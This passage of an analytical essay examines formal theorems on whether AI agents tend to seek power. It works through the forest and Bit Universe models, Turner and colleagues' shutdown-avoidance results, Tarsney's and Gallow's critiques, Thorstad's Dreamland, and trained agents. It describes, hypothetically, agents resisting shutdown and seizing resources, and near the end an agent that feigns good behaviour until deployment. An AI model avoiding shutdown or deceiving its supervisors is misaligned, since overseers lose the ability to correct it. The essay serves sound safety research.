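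Delay matters only if the agent discounts future rewards. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9, let clearing be certain to succeed, and let the agent gain 2 if it buys the wood now. If it pays for the clearing now and gets the firewood k steps later, clearing is worth 5 × 0.9ᵏ − 2. This is 2.05 for a wait of two steps, slightly more than the gain from trade, but about 1.65 for a wait of three, which is less. An impatient agent may therefore prefer trade even when nobody could stop it from taking the forest.

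The paper also argues that resources are never detrimental, since they only give the agent more freedom of action. Neyer objected that more resources mean more things to monitor and maintain, and imagined a machine that plans to extract gas from an empty hole because its sensor there has broken. If storing the firewood loses the agent 1 unit per step, the gain of 3 is gone after three steps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a more careful version of the claim. Adding options cannot lower the best expected value an agent could attain, provided that its old options keep their value and stay available without extra effort or resources. Acquiring resources often violates these conditions, because it takes time, changes the environment or provokes a response.

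### An agent that values the forest a little

So far the agent has been completely indifferent to the forest. Theorem 3 relaxes this. Let Δ be the largest difference that the state of region i can make to the agent's utility. If condition 3 of Theorem 2 is strengthened to

u(π) > u₀ + Δ,

every optimal strategy still includes a non-null action in the region. For the undefended forest this means 13 > 10 + Δ. An agent that values the standing forest as much as 2 paperclips clears it anyway, and one that values it as much as 4 leaves it alone.

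A small regard for the forest has more effect when people resist. The agent loses the forest's value, Δ, only if the clearing succeeds, so it makes the attempt when (5 − Δ)s > 2. The break-even probability of success rises from 0.4 to 0.5 if the forest is worth 1 paperclip to the agent, and to 0.67 if it is worth 2. How much an agent has to care about a region to leave it alone therefore depends on how capable the agent is. This includes its skill in the workshop. If it learns to make ten paperclips from each unit of energy, clearing the undefended forest gains it 30 paperclips, and valuing the forest at 4 is no longer enough to stop it.

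Thorstad objects that human designers choose how much weight the agent gives to the region where people live. They would naturally make that weight large, and the theorems would then imply that resources flow towards people. But the designers have to attach the weight to the right things. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy example, the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of m bits. The agent can burn a bit to gain one unit of energy, which permanently ruins the bit, or spend a unit to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, but gives more weight to those in some regions than in others.

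If the agent gives no weight to one region and the others have at least m zeros between them, every optimal strategy burns all the bits in that region, or all but one. If the agent gives the region some weight, it still leaves at most one 0 there, because it turns the rest into 1s or burns them for energy. Both outcomes are bad for inhabitants who value the region's zeros. "Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" expects real human preferences to fare similarly because they are complicated and independent of the agent's. Thorstad replies that this may be true but doesn't follow from the theorems, and he seems right about that. The Bit Universe also makes extraction as easy as it could be, since burning a bit requires no resources and always works.

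Thorstad suggests other remedies, among them bounded utility and risk aversion. A strict cap on utility blocks Theorem 2, because if the agent gains no utility after its tenth paperclip, u(π) equals u₀ and condition 3 fails. But if utility keeps rising towards a limit without reaching it, the agent still prefers 13 paperclips to 10, and it clears the undefended forest unless it also cares a little about the forest. Risk aversion makes no difference in the model without resistance, which involves no risk. In the version with resistance, we can make the agent risk-averse by setting its utility to the square root of its number of paperclips, and the break-even probability rises only from 0.40 to 0.43.

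### Making an intuition precise

Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that their theorems are not mathematically difficult and will seem trivial to readers who already find Omohundro's arguments obvious. The model is meant to give a formal notion of a convergent instrumental goal and to show that this notion captures relevant parts of the intuition, and it is "not intended to be surprising". Bensinger (2015) announced the paper in *From the MIRI Blog* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares was executive director. Bensinger's summary includes the essential condition that the usefulness of the resources must outweigh the cost of extracting them.

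Thorstad agrees that the results for indifferent agents are unsurprising, noting that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. Tarsney is more concerned with how far the results extend. The model assumes an environment with discrete regions and particular rules for how their states change and how allocated resources generate new ones. He argues that because these assumptions are substantial, the results can give only limited support to a thesis about a wide range of situations.

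Suppose the forest's trees keep the workshop from flooding. An agent that cares only about paperclips then has a good reason to leave them standing. The basic model excludes this reason because one region can affect another only through the agent's resources. We could count dry ground as a resource that the agent uses up when it clears the forest, so that clearing would no longer be a cheap lunch, but we would have to know about the flooding when we wrote the model.

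## Counting the goals that favour power

A second group of theorems does not use the forest model's regions and resources, and assumes much less about the agent's goal. The modeller fixes what the agent can do, draws goals for it at random, and counts how often the option that gives it more power serves the goal better. If that option is better for most goals, power is a convergent means in roughly Bostrom's sense.

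Suppose a robot stands in a hallway and has to end up permanently in one of four states. It can let its owner switch it off, or it can stay on and settle in the kitchen, the workshop or the library. We know nothing about its goal, so we treat each state as equally likely to be the one it values most. The robot allows shutdown only if "off" is its favourite, which has a probability of 1/4, so it stays on with a probability of 3/4. In general, with one shutdown outcome and N outcomes that the robot can reach only by staying on, staying on wins with probability

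N / (N + 1).

With N = 99, this is 99%. This requires only that the robot's favourite outcome lie elsewhere, not that the robot fear death.

N is a capability assumption because it depends on which doors the robot can open, and the calculation doesn't determine that. A robot that can't open the workshop or library door has only the kitchen, so N is 1 and the probability of staying on is 1/2. If it learns to open one of those doors, the probability rises to 2/3, and with both it reaches 3/4. We draw the goal in the same way each time and change only the option set.

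N also depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Suppose the owner might store the switched-off robot in a cupboard, on a shelf or in the garage, and we count these as three outcomes. Staying on then leads to the best outcome only half the time. We could raise that fraction again by counting each tile of the kitchen floor as a separate outcome of staying on. With k shutdown outcomes the formula becomes N/(N + k), and we can get almost any answer by choosing k and N. Equal chances make sense only if the outcomes differ in ways relevant to the robot's possible goals.

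### Power in a Markov decision process

The best-known version of this method, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), uses a Markov decision process. This is a model with a finite set of states in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and the agent's action. A reward function R gives each state a number, and at every step the agent receives the number for its current state, with later rewards discounted by γ. The robot's house is a Markov decision process, and "off" is a terminal state, which no action can leave.

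Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let V(x, R) be the total discounted reward that an optimal agent collects from state x onwards if its reward function is R. (The paper's letter for a state is again s.) If we draw R from some probability distribution, the power of state x is

Power(x) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V(x, R) − R(x)].

The formula subtracts R(x) because the agent has no control over where it already is. A reward of 1 at every later step would be worth γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ), so the factor in front turns the total into an average reward per step.

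Suppose we draw each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A switched-off robot gets the off state's reward forever, so its power is 1/2. A robot that can choose between two states and remain in the better one has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. With n such states, the power is n/(n + 1). If the robot can stay in one state but only visit the other briefly, it gets less from the second, so its power falls between 1/2 and 2/3, at about 0.61 for γ = 0.5.

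The formula uses the value for an *optimal* agent, which finds the best policy however obscure it is. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy has you buy the winning lottery ticket, but we would hardly say that you have the power to win the lottery. In their example, an agent first goes left or right. The left has two final states, and half of the available actions lead to each. The right has three, but two of them each require one particular action out of 10^(10^10). With rewards drawn uniformly, an agent that can find every action has a power of 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so for it the right side effectively has one final state and a power of 1/2. This agent therefore gains more power by going left, while the optimal agent gains more by going right.

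### Shuffling the rewards

An average over reward functions depends on the distribution we draw them from. For example, if every reward function in the distribution puts all its reward on the off state, the off state has the most power. To avoid choosing one distribution, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider all the ways to shuffle its rewards among the states.

For example, there are 24 ways to assign the rewards 5, 2, 1 and 0 to the robot's four final states. The off state gets the 5 in six of them, and in the other eighteen the robot does better by staying on. The proportion is the same for any four different numbers. A claim holds for "most" reward functions, in the paper's sense, if it is true in at least as many arrangements as its opposite, whichever numbers we start with. Turner and colleagues apply the same test to probability distributions over reward functions.

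Their two main theorems compare what the agent can do after different choices. The first uses visit distributions, which record the discounted number of visits a policy makes to each state. A set A of visit distributions contains a *copy* of a set B if swapping some pairs of states, and leaving the rest alone, turns B into a subset of A.

**Theorem on keeping options open.** Suppose the visit distributions available after action a contain a copy of those available after action b. Then, for every discount factor:

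1. Action a leads to at least as much power as b for most distributions of rewards, provided that the agent cannot return to its present state after b.
2. Action a is optimal at least as often as b under most distributions, provided that the agent can get to the states on either side only by taking a or b now, or an action with the same effect.

This is because swapping the rewards of the paired states turns any reward function that makes b strictly better into one that makes a strictly better. No two reward functions become the same one after the swap, so those that favour b cannot outnumber those that favour a. If a also offers something worthwhile beyond the copy, the theorem no longer holds with a and b exchanged.

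The copy condition is hard to satisfy. If the three rooms lie beyond a corridor in which the robot cannot stop, rewards from a room start one step later than rewards from the off state, so no room is an exact copy of "off" for a robot that discounts the future. With evenly drawn rewards, staying on is then optimal with probability 1/2 + γ/4. With the same three rooms, this rises from 50% for a robot that cares only about the next step to 62.5% for γ = 0.5 and 72.5% for γ = 0.9, because the robot benefits from the choice of rooms only if it values later rewards.

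The other main theorem removes this difficulty by assuming an agent that maximises its average reward over an endless future. That average depends only on the states the agent keeps visiting in the long run, not on how long it takes to reach them.

**Theorem on long-run outcomes.** Let D and D′ be sets of long-run visiting patterns the agent can reach. If D contains a copy of D′, and the patterns in D and D′ share no states with any other pattern that could be uniquely best, then most reward functions favour ending up in D at least as often as in D′.

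So the agent tends not to stay forever in any given state if it has others to choose from. It may still pass through that state, as a robot might cross the centre of a room without staying there. But an agent can't leave a terminal state, so if it prefers to end up elsewhere, it must never enter one. Turner and colleagues use this reasoning to get from counting long-run outcomes to the conclusion that agents tend to avoid shutdown.

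"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" applies the result to Pac-Man, keeping the game's rules but replacing the score with an arbitrary reward function. In one position, the player dies immediately by going left but can reach thousands of long-run outcomes by going another way, so most reward functions favour not going left. However, each "game over" state displays the final position, so dying in different places leads to different states. Some of these outcomes are therefore deaths elsewhere in the maze, and the count is better evidence that most reward functions favour avoiding this death than that they favour avoiding death altogether.

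An action that leads to more power can be optimal less often. In one of the paper's examples, going north gives the agent a power of 3/4 and going north-east gives it 2/3, yet north is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. Going north lets the agent end up in one extra place, but it is a detour to the places that both routes reach, so only an agent that wants the extra place has a reason to go north.

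Turner and colleagues conclude that agents which maximise average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them, "if physically possible", and that condition is the capability assumption. If the robot's owner has a switch that the robot cannot influence, the model has no action that avoids shutdown, so there are no goals to count that favour avoiding it. Turner and colleagues also caution that their results do not prove that superintelligent machines will seek power, since the results concern optimal policies in finite processes whose current state the agent can see. Later theorems extend the approach to agents that choose imperfectly and to trained agents.

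### Option sets and gambles

Tarsney generalises the argument by removing step-by-step rewards and returning to decision trees, in which only the final outcome counts. Each policy gives the agent a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome. The option set at a fork contains all the lotteries the agent can get from there, including those it gets by choosing at random between policies. An agent gains power when its option set becomes larger, in one of several senses.

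Tarsney's random agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function is drawn from a distribution that meets three conditions. The distribution must be *symmetric*, meaning that swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change how probable the utility function is. It must be *regular*, meaning that it gives some probability to every region of possible utilities, however small. It must also give no probability to an agent that values all outcomes equally, since such an agent has no goals.

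A way of ranking option sets is *weakly* convergent if the random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked set as the lower one. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked set, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Each of these must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions. Tarsney examines four rankings.

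| Set A gives more power than set B if | What Tarsney proves |
|---|---|
| A contains all of B and something more (inclusion) | Strict convergence |
| B lies wholly in the interior of A (interiority) | Absolute convergence |
| A contains a relabelled copy of B and something more (permuted inclusion) | Weak convergence only |
| A relabelled copy of B lies wholly in the interior of A (permuted interiority) | Strict convergence |

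Interiority requires A to extend beyond B in every direction. Suppose there are three outcomes. A weak agent can get only an even gamble, with a probability of 1/3 for each. A stronger agent can raise any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves 1/4 for each of the others. The stronger agent does better whatever its goal, unless it is indifferent between all three outcomes, because it can shift probability towards its favourite.

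With plain inclusion, the extra lotteries might not interest the agent, so it is more likely, but not certain, to choose the larger set. With permuted inclusion, they may not make that choice more likely at all. In Tarsney's example, going up gives the agent outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down lets it choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower ones, so the lower set contains a permuted copy of the upper set plus one more lottery. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, and one that prefers outcome 2 goes down. The additional lottery benefits only agents that would have gone down anyway, so going up and going down remain equally likely.

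Tarsney uses inclusion to support some familiar instrumental goals. A destroyed agent has a single lottery left, and a surviving agent could presumably get the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival gives it at least as large an option set. Free information cannot shrink the option set either, because the agent can ignore what it learns. Money and computing power may extend the set in every direction. Tarsney acknowledges some idealisation in all of these arguments, most of all the one about resources. In the survival case, a machine that does nothing still takes up space and may worry its owner, so its lottery is not exactly the one it would get if it were destroyed.

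One objection is that such results may be true by definition. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) argues that if "power" means an ability to pursue your ends without giving anything up, it is obviously useful to have, and the claim is uninteresting. A 2023 draft of the paper added that free birthday candles are useful in the same sense. Tarsney replies that his results also bear on what agents will *give up* for power. Suppose the stronger position in the three-outcome example comes with a probability p of a disaster worth 0. An agent with utilities of 1, 0 and 0 gets an expected utility of 1/3 from the even gamble and 1/2 from the stronger position, so it accepts any p below 1/3. An agent with utilities of 1, 1 and 0 gets 2/3 and 3/4, so it accepts only a p below 1/9. Every agent that is not wholly indifferent accepts some risk to gain the stronger position, though such an agent need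 not accept any risk to get birthday candles.

### Options that power cannot rank

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so none of the four rankings applies. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can cover these choices. Suppose an agent faces three outcomes and has to choose between two abilities. The first lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others.

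| Agent's utilities | Expected utility of striking one out | Expected utility of raising one |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 (easy to please) | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1, 0, 0 (hard to please) | 0.5 | 0.6 |

An agent that finds most outcomes good prefers the ability to rule out a bad outcome, while an agent that finds most outcomes bad prefers the ability to make a good one more likely. Tarsney's three conditions can hold whether nearly all random agents are of the first kind or nearly all are of the second. We therefore can't predict an agent's choice from any ranking of the two abilities unless we know more about what the agent is likely to want.

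The difficulty almost disappears for an agent that could get close to *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power has every possible lottery in its option set. If an agent can bring about any outcome with a probability of at least 0.95, and its utilities run from 0 to 1, it can expect a utility of at least 0.95 whatever its goal. Nearly every agent will want this position, except one that already expects something almost as good, like the easy-to-please agent in the table. Tarsney contrasts this case with a world much like the present one, in which even the most powerful cannot get close to absolute power and seeking power is very risky. In such a world, we may learn little from instrumental convergence about what agents will do, so the prediction that they will seek power is strongest when the modeller assumes the greatest capability.

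Tarsney leaves it to future research to calculate how often a random agent would seek power if its chances of success were limited and failure left it worse off. The robot in the hallway gives a rough idea. Suppose its attempt to stay on succeeds with probability s and otherwise leaves it switched off. If trying doesn't reduce its utility, the share of goals that favour trying is N/(N + 1) for any s above zero, because even a small chance of a better outcome is worth taking. If the attempt instead lowers the robot's utility by C whether or not it works, the robot tries only if s times the difference between its best outcome and "off" exceeds C. With utilities drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and C = 0.1, the shares are as follows.

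| Chance of success s | Three outcomes from staying on | Ninety-nine outcomes from staying on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 79% |
| 0.2 | 27% | 49% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |

The share cannot exceed 1 − C/s however many outcomes we add, because a large option set makes the robot likely to prefer an outcome beyond the door but doesn't make the door easier to force.

### Random desires and even odds

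Gallow also draws an agent's desires at random, but comes to a more sceptical conclusion. His agent, Sia, has a utility for each way the world might turn out. These utilities are independent and symmetrically distributed around a common average. Gallow proves that Sia is then exactly as likely to prefer act A to act B as the reverse. The difference in expected utility between the acts is a sum of independent terms, each as likely to favour one act as the other, so the whole sum is too.

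This is compatible with the robot's 3/4. The kitchen, the workshop and the library each beat "off" half the time, but "off" is the best option only when it beats all three, which happens a quarter of the time. Gallow's even odds apply to a comparison between two complete plans, while N/(N + 1) is the chance that the best of N plans beats one other plan.

Gallow finds that randomly chosen desires make three tendencies more likely than chance:

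- **Leaving less to chance.** If the desires follow a normal distribution, the spread of an act's possible expected utilities is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. This root is 1 for a certain outcome and 1/2 for an even gamble over four. The more predictable act is therefore more often the best of several, and also more often the worst.
- **Keeping more choices for later.** Suppose Sia can take today's prize or wait for one of N later prizes. If she can count on choosing the best of them when the time comes, she waits unless today's prize beats them all, so the probability of waiting is N/(N + 1) again.
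- **Preserving her desires.** Suppose Sia can keep her desires and then choose between two outcomes, or change them in a way that makes her later choice certain. Keeping them gives her the better of two possible worlds, and changing them gives her a third. If we draw the three values from the same distribution, keeping her desires wins with probability 2/3.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take the means to a goal it has. This doesn't change Gallow's arithmetic, in which Sia judges both futures by the desires she has when she chooses, but it raises the question of whether rationality requires her to judge them that way.

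Gallow finds no such tendency towards self-improvement, technology or resources, and none towards survival as such. His draft supports the point about survival with a game of Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death and face the same choice again if she survives. More plans begin with playing than with stopping, so if Sia picks a whole plan in advance, she is much more likely to play. The tendency towards more choices can therefore lead her to risk her life.

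Tarsney finds that survival wins because Tarsney and Gallow divide up the outcomes differently. For Tarsney, an agent that lives and does nothing can end up with the same lottery as a dead one. Gallow's possible worlds include the choice Sia made, so no two acts can lead to the same world and no option set contains another. He defends this division with the example of an agent that wants to calculate pi and might dislike taking time off to disempower humanity. That is a fair point about agents that care how they spend their time, but the division becomes a problem when Gallow also treats the values of all these worlds as independent, because two worlds that differ only in a trivial detail then count as two separate chances to satisfy Sia.

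Commenters on the draft objected to this assumption because similar worlds should usually have similar values. Another commenter, whose own assumptions about desires were close to Gallow's, imagined an agent that could either make a million small changes to the world or improve its technology first and then make 999,999 larger ones. For any two particular plans, each might be equally likely to be the better one, but nearly all of the *best* plans could still begin with the improvement. In the same exchange, Gallow said that power-seeking plans may be more numerous but may also leave more to chance, and that he did not know which tendency was stronger.

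Resources can be convergently useful even when they do not increase the number of options, because they can make the options more different from one another. Suppose an agent can set a room to 19, 20 or 21 degrees, and better equipment would let it choose 10, 20 or 30 instead. If the value of each temperature is independent of the others, neither machine is more likely to offer the better option. But an agent that likes 20 degrees will probably like 19 and 21 about as much. If it values those three equally, while the values of 10, 20 and 30 remain independent, the old machine in effect offers one outcome and the new one offers three, including the old one. The new machine is then better for two-thirds of goals and equally good for the rest.

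Some people have suggested to Gallow that resources and technology would cost a superintelligence much less to acquire. He answers in the draft that this assumes something about its desires, because a cost is something you don't want. He is right that an agent's goal determines whether it minds spending an hour on a task, but whether the task takes an hour or a century depends on its capability.

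### Dreamland and the limits of counting

One of Thorstad's three challenges to the theorems of Turner and colleagues is *premise shifting*. The theorems concern a tendency to keep options open and avoid shutdown, which falls well short of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, or seeking power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. An agent could keep its options open to be in the best position to save the whales or drink green tea. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents will accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but they do not prove it. Thorstad adds, following Gallow, that disempowering people might even reduce the agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

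This challenge succeeds against any attempt to derive catastrophe from the theorems alone. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get whatever toppings they asked for. Each friend has absolute power in Tarsney's sense, but none has taken power from the others. Power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't give way, which is a further premise. Avoiding shutdown still matters in its own right, because people who cannot switch off a misbehaving machine have lost one way of correcting their mistakes.

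Thorstad's next challenge, *threat durability*, is that designers might easily remove the danger the theorems identify. He replaces the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but it can never leave.

Suppose the robot can choose between its three rooms and a Dreamland with 97 states. If each of the 100 final states is equally likely to be its favourite, it has a 97% probability of entering Dreamland. The theorem on keeping options open leads to the same conclusion whenever Dreamland contains a copy of what the rooms offer. Thorstad concludes that defenders of the theorems face a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, designers have a simple remedy. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all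 the states in Dreamland are much the same, they give up the counting method they used to predict that the agent would avoid shutdown.

The second answer is better, and it still allows some counting. Suppose the agent's possible goals distinguish only g groups among the 97 states, and each group is as likely as each room to contain the agent's favourite. The probability of entering Dreamland is then g/(g + 3). This is 1/4 if all sheep-counting is alike, the same as for "off", and 97% only if each of the 97 states could matter as much as a whole room. To keep the conclusion about shutdown, a defender has to argue that staying on leads to many outcomes that differ in ways that matter for the agent's goals. This is plausible for an agent whose goals concern the outside world, where it might prove theorems, make paperclips or cure diseases. But that is a judgement about goals and outcomes, which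 the theorems do not provide.

Dreamland also depends on a capability assumption, since Thorstad stipulates that no agent ever gets out. If a clever agent could find an exit, it could enter without giving up the rooms, and its presence in Dreamland would not guarantee good behaviour.

The last challenge is *motivational inertness*. An agent acts on the values it has, and what it would do if we shuffled them has no effect on its behaviour. Thorstad considers an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. This agent shuts itself down, even though most shuffles of these numbers would make it avoid shutdown. He compares it to his own choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. It would be odd to say that he could easily have had the opposite values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list would make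 most shuffles favour a crime, but it wouldn't make him more likely to commit one.

The obvious reply is that counting measures our ignorance of a future agent's goal, and we know much more about Thorstad than about a machine that nobody has built. Turner and colleagues say that, without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to create incentives to seek power. They acknowledge that we do have some prior information, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Thorstad argued in an earlier version of his paper that a result that ignores the designers shows at most that designers should use some judgement. A commenter on Gallow's draft went further and said that the only non-arbitrary distribution over goals is the one that actual training produces.

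We can include that information in the count. Let q be the probability that training gives the robot a goal for which allowing shutdown is best, and suppose that otherwise its goal is as good as random. The robot then stays on with probability

(1 − q) × N/(N + 1).

With q = 0.9, this is 7.5% for a robot with three rooms and 9.9% for one with ninety-nine outcomes. Once N is fairly large, adding more options barely changes the result, which depends almost entirely on q. Tarsney does not claim that real AI agents' goals will be close to random, but remarks that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. Someone who thinks 9.9% is also too high can argue for a higher q, or that when training fails, the resulting goals are much closer to the intended ones than randomly drawn goals would be.

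## Agents that search and choose imperfectly

Counting goals gives clean results when the agent always finds and chooses its best option. Real agents overlook good plans, and sometimes they find the best plan but choose another. Turner and colleagues expected later work to extend their theory from optimal policies to the policies AI systems learn. A simple first step is to model how an agent finds plans separately from how it chooses between them.

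### Finding a plan and choosing it

Suppose one in every 1,000 plans that an agent might think of would gain it power. If the agent thinks up n plans independently, it meets at least one such plan with probability

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

This is 9.5% for n = 100, 63% for n = 1,000 and about 99.995% for n = 10,000. The parameter n stands for search effort, which grows with the agent's time and computing power.

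Now suppose the agent already has 1,000 harmless plans in front of it, each worth 10, and one power-gaining plan worth 11. It picks each plan with a probability proportional to exp(βU), where U is the plan's expected utility. The parameter β stands for how strongly the agent favours better plans. At β = 0 it picks at random, and as β grows it comes closer to an optimal agent. It picks the power-gaining plan with probability

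e^β / (1000 + e^β),

which is 0.27% at β = 1, 50% at β = 6.9 and about 96% at β = 10.

We can also combine the two steps, so the agent samples n plans and then chooses among them by this rule. Its chance of picking a power-gaining plan is as follows.

| Plans sampled | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.27% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.27% | 95% |

At β = 1, searching a hundred times harder makes practically no difference, because the number of harmless plans the agent finds also grows a hundredfold. At n = 100, even an agent that chooses perfectly seeks power only 9.5% of the time, because it can't pick a plan it never thought of. Someone who predicts that a smarter agent will seek power therefore has to say whether it will be better at finding plans, at choosing them, or at both.

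These numbers depend on several simplifications. The effect of β depends on how much the plans differ in value. If the power-gaining plan were worth 20 instead of 11, an agent with β = 1 would pick it as often as the agent with β = 10 does now. So a fairly careless agent may still seek power reliably when it has a lot to gain.

The figure of one in 1,000 depends as much on how the agent thinks up plans as on the world. If a plan needs twenty correct steps and the agent guesses each one correctly half the time, it will think of the plan about once in a million attempts, so it has just under a 1% chance of finding the plan in 10,000 attempts. An agent that can build on partial successes would need far fewer attempts. One with a blind spot like KataGo's might never find the plan, however large n is.

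The example also assumes that the agent values every plan correctly. Suppose instead that one plan in 1,000 is a hopeless takeover that the agent wrongly values at 11. The arithmetic is the same, so more search and firmer choice make the agent more likely to attempt it. More generally, increasing n and β without improving the agent's judgement of its own chances makes it more likely to find and attempt plans that it overvalues.

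### Decision-makers that a new goal can redirect

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the counting argument to many kinds of imperfect agent. It models an agent as a procedure that takes a parameter, such as a utility function or the reward function for training, and returns a decision. In the paper's version of Pac-Man, the player can die at once, reach a cherry or reach an apple. Let A contain the death and B the two fruits. The procedure is *retargetable* from A to B in N ways (n in the paper) if every parameter that favours A has N rearrangements that favour B, and these rearrangements are all distinct. For example, a maximiser that values death at 10, the cherry at 5 and the apple at 0 chooses death. Swapping the value of death with that of either fruit makes it choose that fruit, so N is 2.

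**Theorem on retargetable procedures.** If a procedure is retargetable from A to B in N ways, then for any parameter, at least N times as many of its rearrangements favour B over A as favour A over B.

The proof again counts swaps, but each parameter now has N swaps instead of one. Excluding ties, the share favouring B is therefore at least N/(N + 1), the same fraction as for optimal agents in the hallway robot example.

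Turner and Tadepalli prove that retargetable agents include those that choose in proportion to exp(βU), those that take the best of k randomly drawn options, and satisficers, which pick at random among the options above some threshold. Even agents that always take the worst option are retargetable. A procedure is not retargetable if it takes the same option whatever the value of its parameter.

The hallway robot helps explain why so much still holds when agents choose imperfectly. The rewards 5, 2, 1 and 0 can be assigned to its three rooms and the off state in 24 ways. At β = 1, the robot is more likely to switch off than to stay on in the same six arrangements as an optimal robot. At β = 0.1, it is more likely to stay on in all 24. Averaged over the arrangements, the probability of staying on is 3/4 at both values of β, as it would be if the robot ignored its rewards and chose at random.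 So the tendency to stay on comes from the number of rooms and requires no skill in choosing between them.

The robot must still reach whatever outcome it picks. Turner and Tadepalli similarly distinguish turning a steering wheel at random from driving to a randomly chosen destination. Their theorem relaxes the assumption about how the agent chooses, but applying it to final outcomes still assumes that the agent can reach them.

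They illustrate the difference with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure in rooms full of traps. Suppose the player has five possible first moves and dies unless it climbs down a ladder. An agent that judges each move by a reward attached to the move itself will usually choose one of the other four and die. An agent with the foresight to pick the final outcome it wants and plan backwards will usually climb down, because it can reach many more outcomes if it survives.

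When an agent is trained, its learning algorithm must also explore well enough for changes in reward to affect what it does. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room under any of the reward settings that Turner and Tadepalli consider, which give points for items the player holds at the end. Rearranging the rewards therefore has no effect on whether it leaves. An algorithm that could explore three more rooms and find a sword there would be retargetable. If it stayed in the first room, the key there must be worth more to it than the sword, so swapping their values would make it leave to get the sword.

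Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable. They used the same reasoning to explain why the agents of 2022 were safe. These agents had incentives to stay switched on but could not learn the long sequences of actions this required. The explanation depends mainly on Discovery, as it should. Turner and Tadepalli also acknowledge that their results are no cause for concern if the agent's goals match human interests, and do not apply if its decisions are not retargetable.

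### Goals that fit the training

Shuffling all of an agent's rewards ignores what its designers trained it to do. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) shuffle only the rewards that training leaves open. They define the *training-compatible goal set* as all the reward functions for which the agent's actions in training were optimal. For example, if the coin in the video game CoinRun is always at the end of the level during training, an agent that wants the coin behaves the same as one that wants to reach the end. If the designers then move the coin, the second agent runs past it.

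Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. They assume it can no longer reach any state it saw in training, so swapping rewards among the states it can still reach leaves its behaviour in training unchanged. The agent can visit the shutdown state only once but can revisit some of the others repeatedly. If it prefers shutdown under one goal, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state it can revisit often enough gives a goal under which it carries on. With N such states, the agent prefers to avoid shutdown under at least N/(N + 1) of the compatible goals.

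"Often enough" means that the discounted number of visits is above 1. If the agent reaches a state after k steps and stays there, this number is γ^(k−1)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, it is above 1 for states up to 22 steps away, and at γ = 0.5, only for states one step away. A more patient agent therefore has a larger N.

The bound can be far from the actual share. Suppose a robot can shut down or move to one of three rooms, each one step away, with γ = 0.9 and rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Staying in a room forever is worth ten times that room's reward, while shutdown gives its reward only once. Shutdown is then best for just one goal in 4,000, compared with one in four if the off state keeps giving its reward forever, as it does in Turner and colleagues' model. If rewards are instead drawn between −1 and 1, shutdown is best for about 13% of goals, mainly because it avoids three rooms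 that all have negative rewards. Krakovna and Kramar exclude such cases by assuming that no reward is negative.

The paper lists this as a simplifying assumption, along with assuming that the agent learns a goal at all and that training picks the goal at random from the compatible set. It models the source of the goal more realistically, but the agent still takes the best action for that goal, both in training and afterwards.

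I think the random draw only moves the difficulty. It assumes that the rewards of unseen states are unrelated to everything the agent has learned, but both goals in the CoinRun example, the coin and the end of the level, carry over to new levels in an orderly way. A robot that has learned to do what its owner asks may carry that over to new situations too. If so, we are not free to swap the reward for obeying a shutdown request with the reward for sitting in the library.

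*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a different reason to expect power-seeking after training, which does not involve a random draw. An agent with a misaligned goal may behave well during training because it predicts that supervisors would penalise anything else. It then earns high rewards, which reinforce the goal, and it seeks power more openly once it detects that training is over. This argument requires an agent that can predict how its supervisors will react and distinguish training from deployment, and these capabilities are much more specific than a large n or β.

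### Limiting optimisation on purpose

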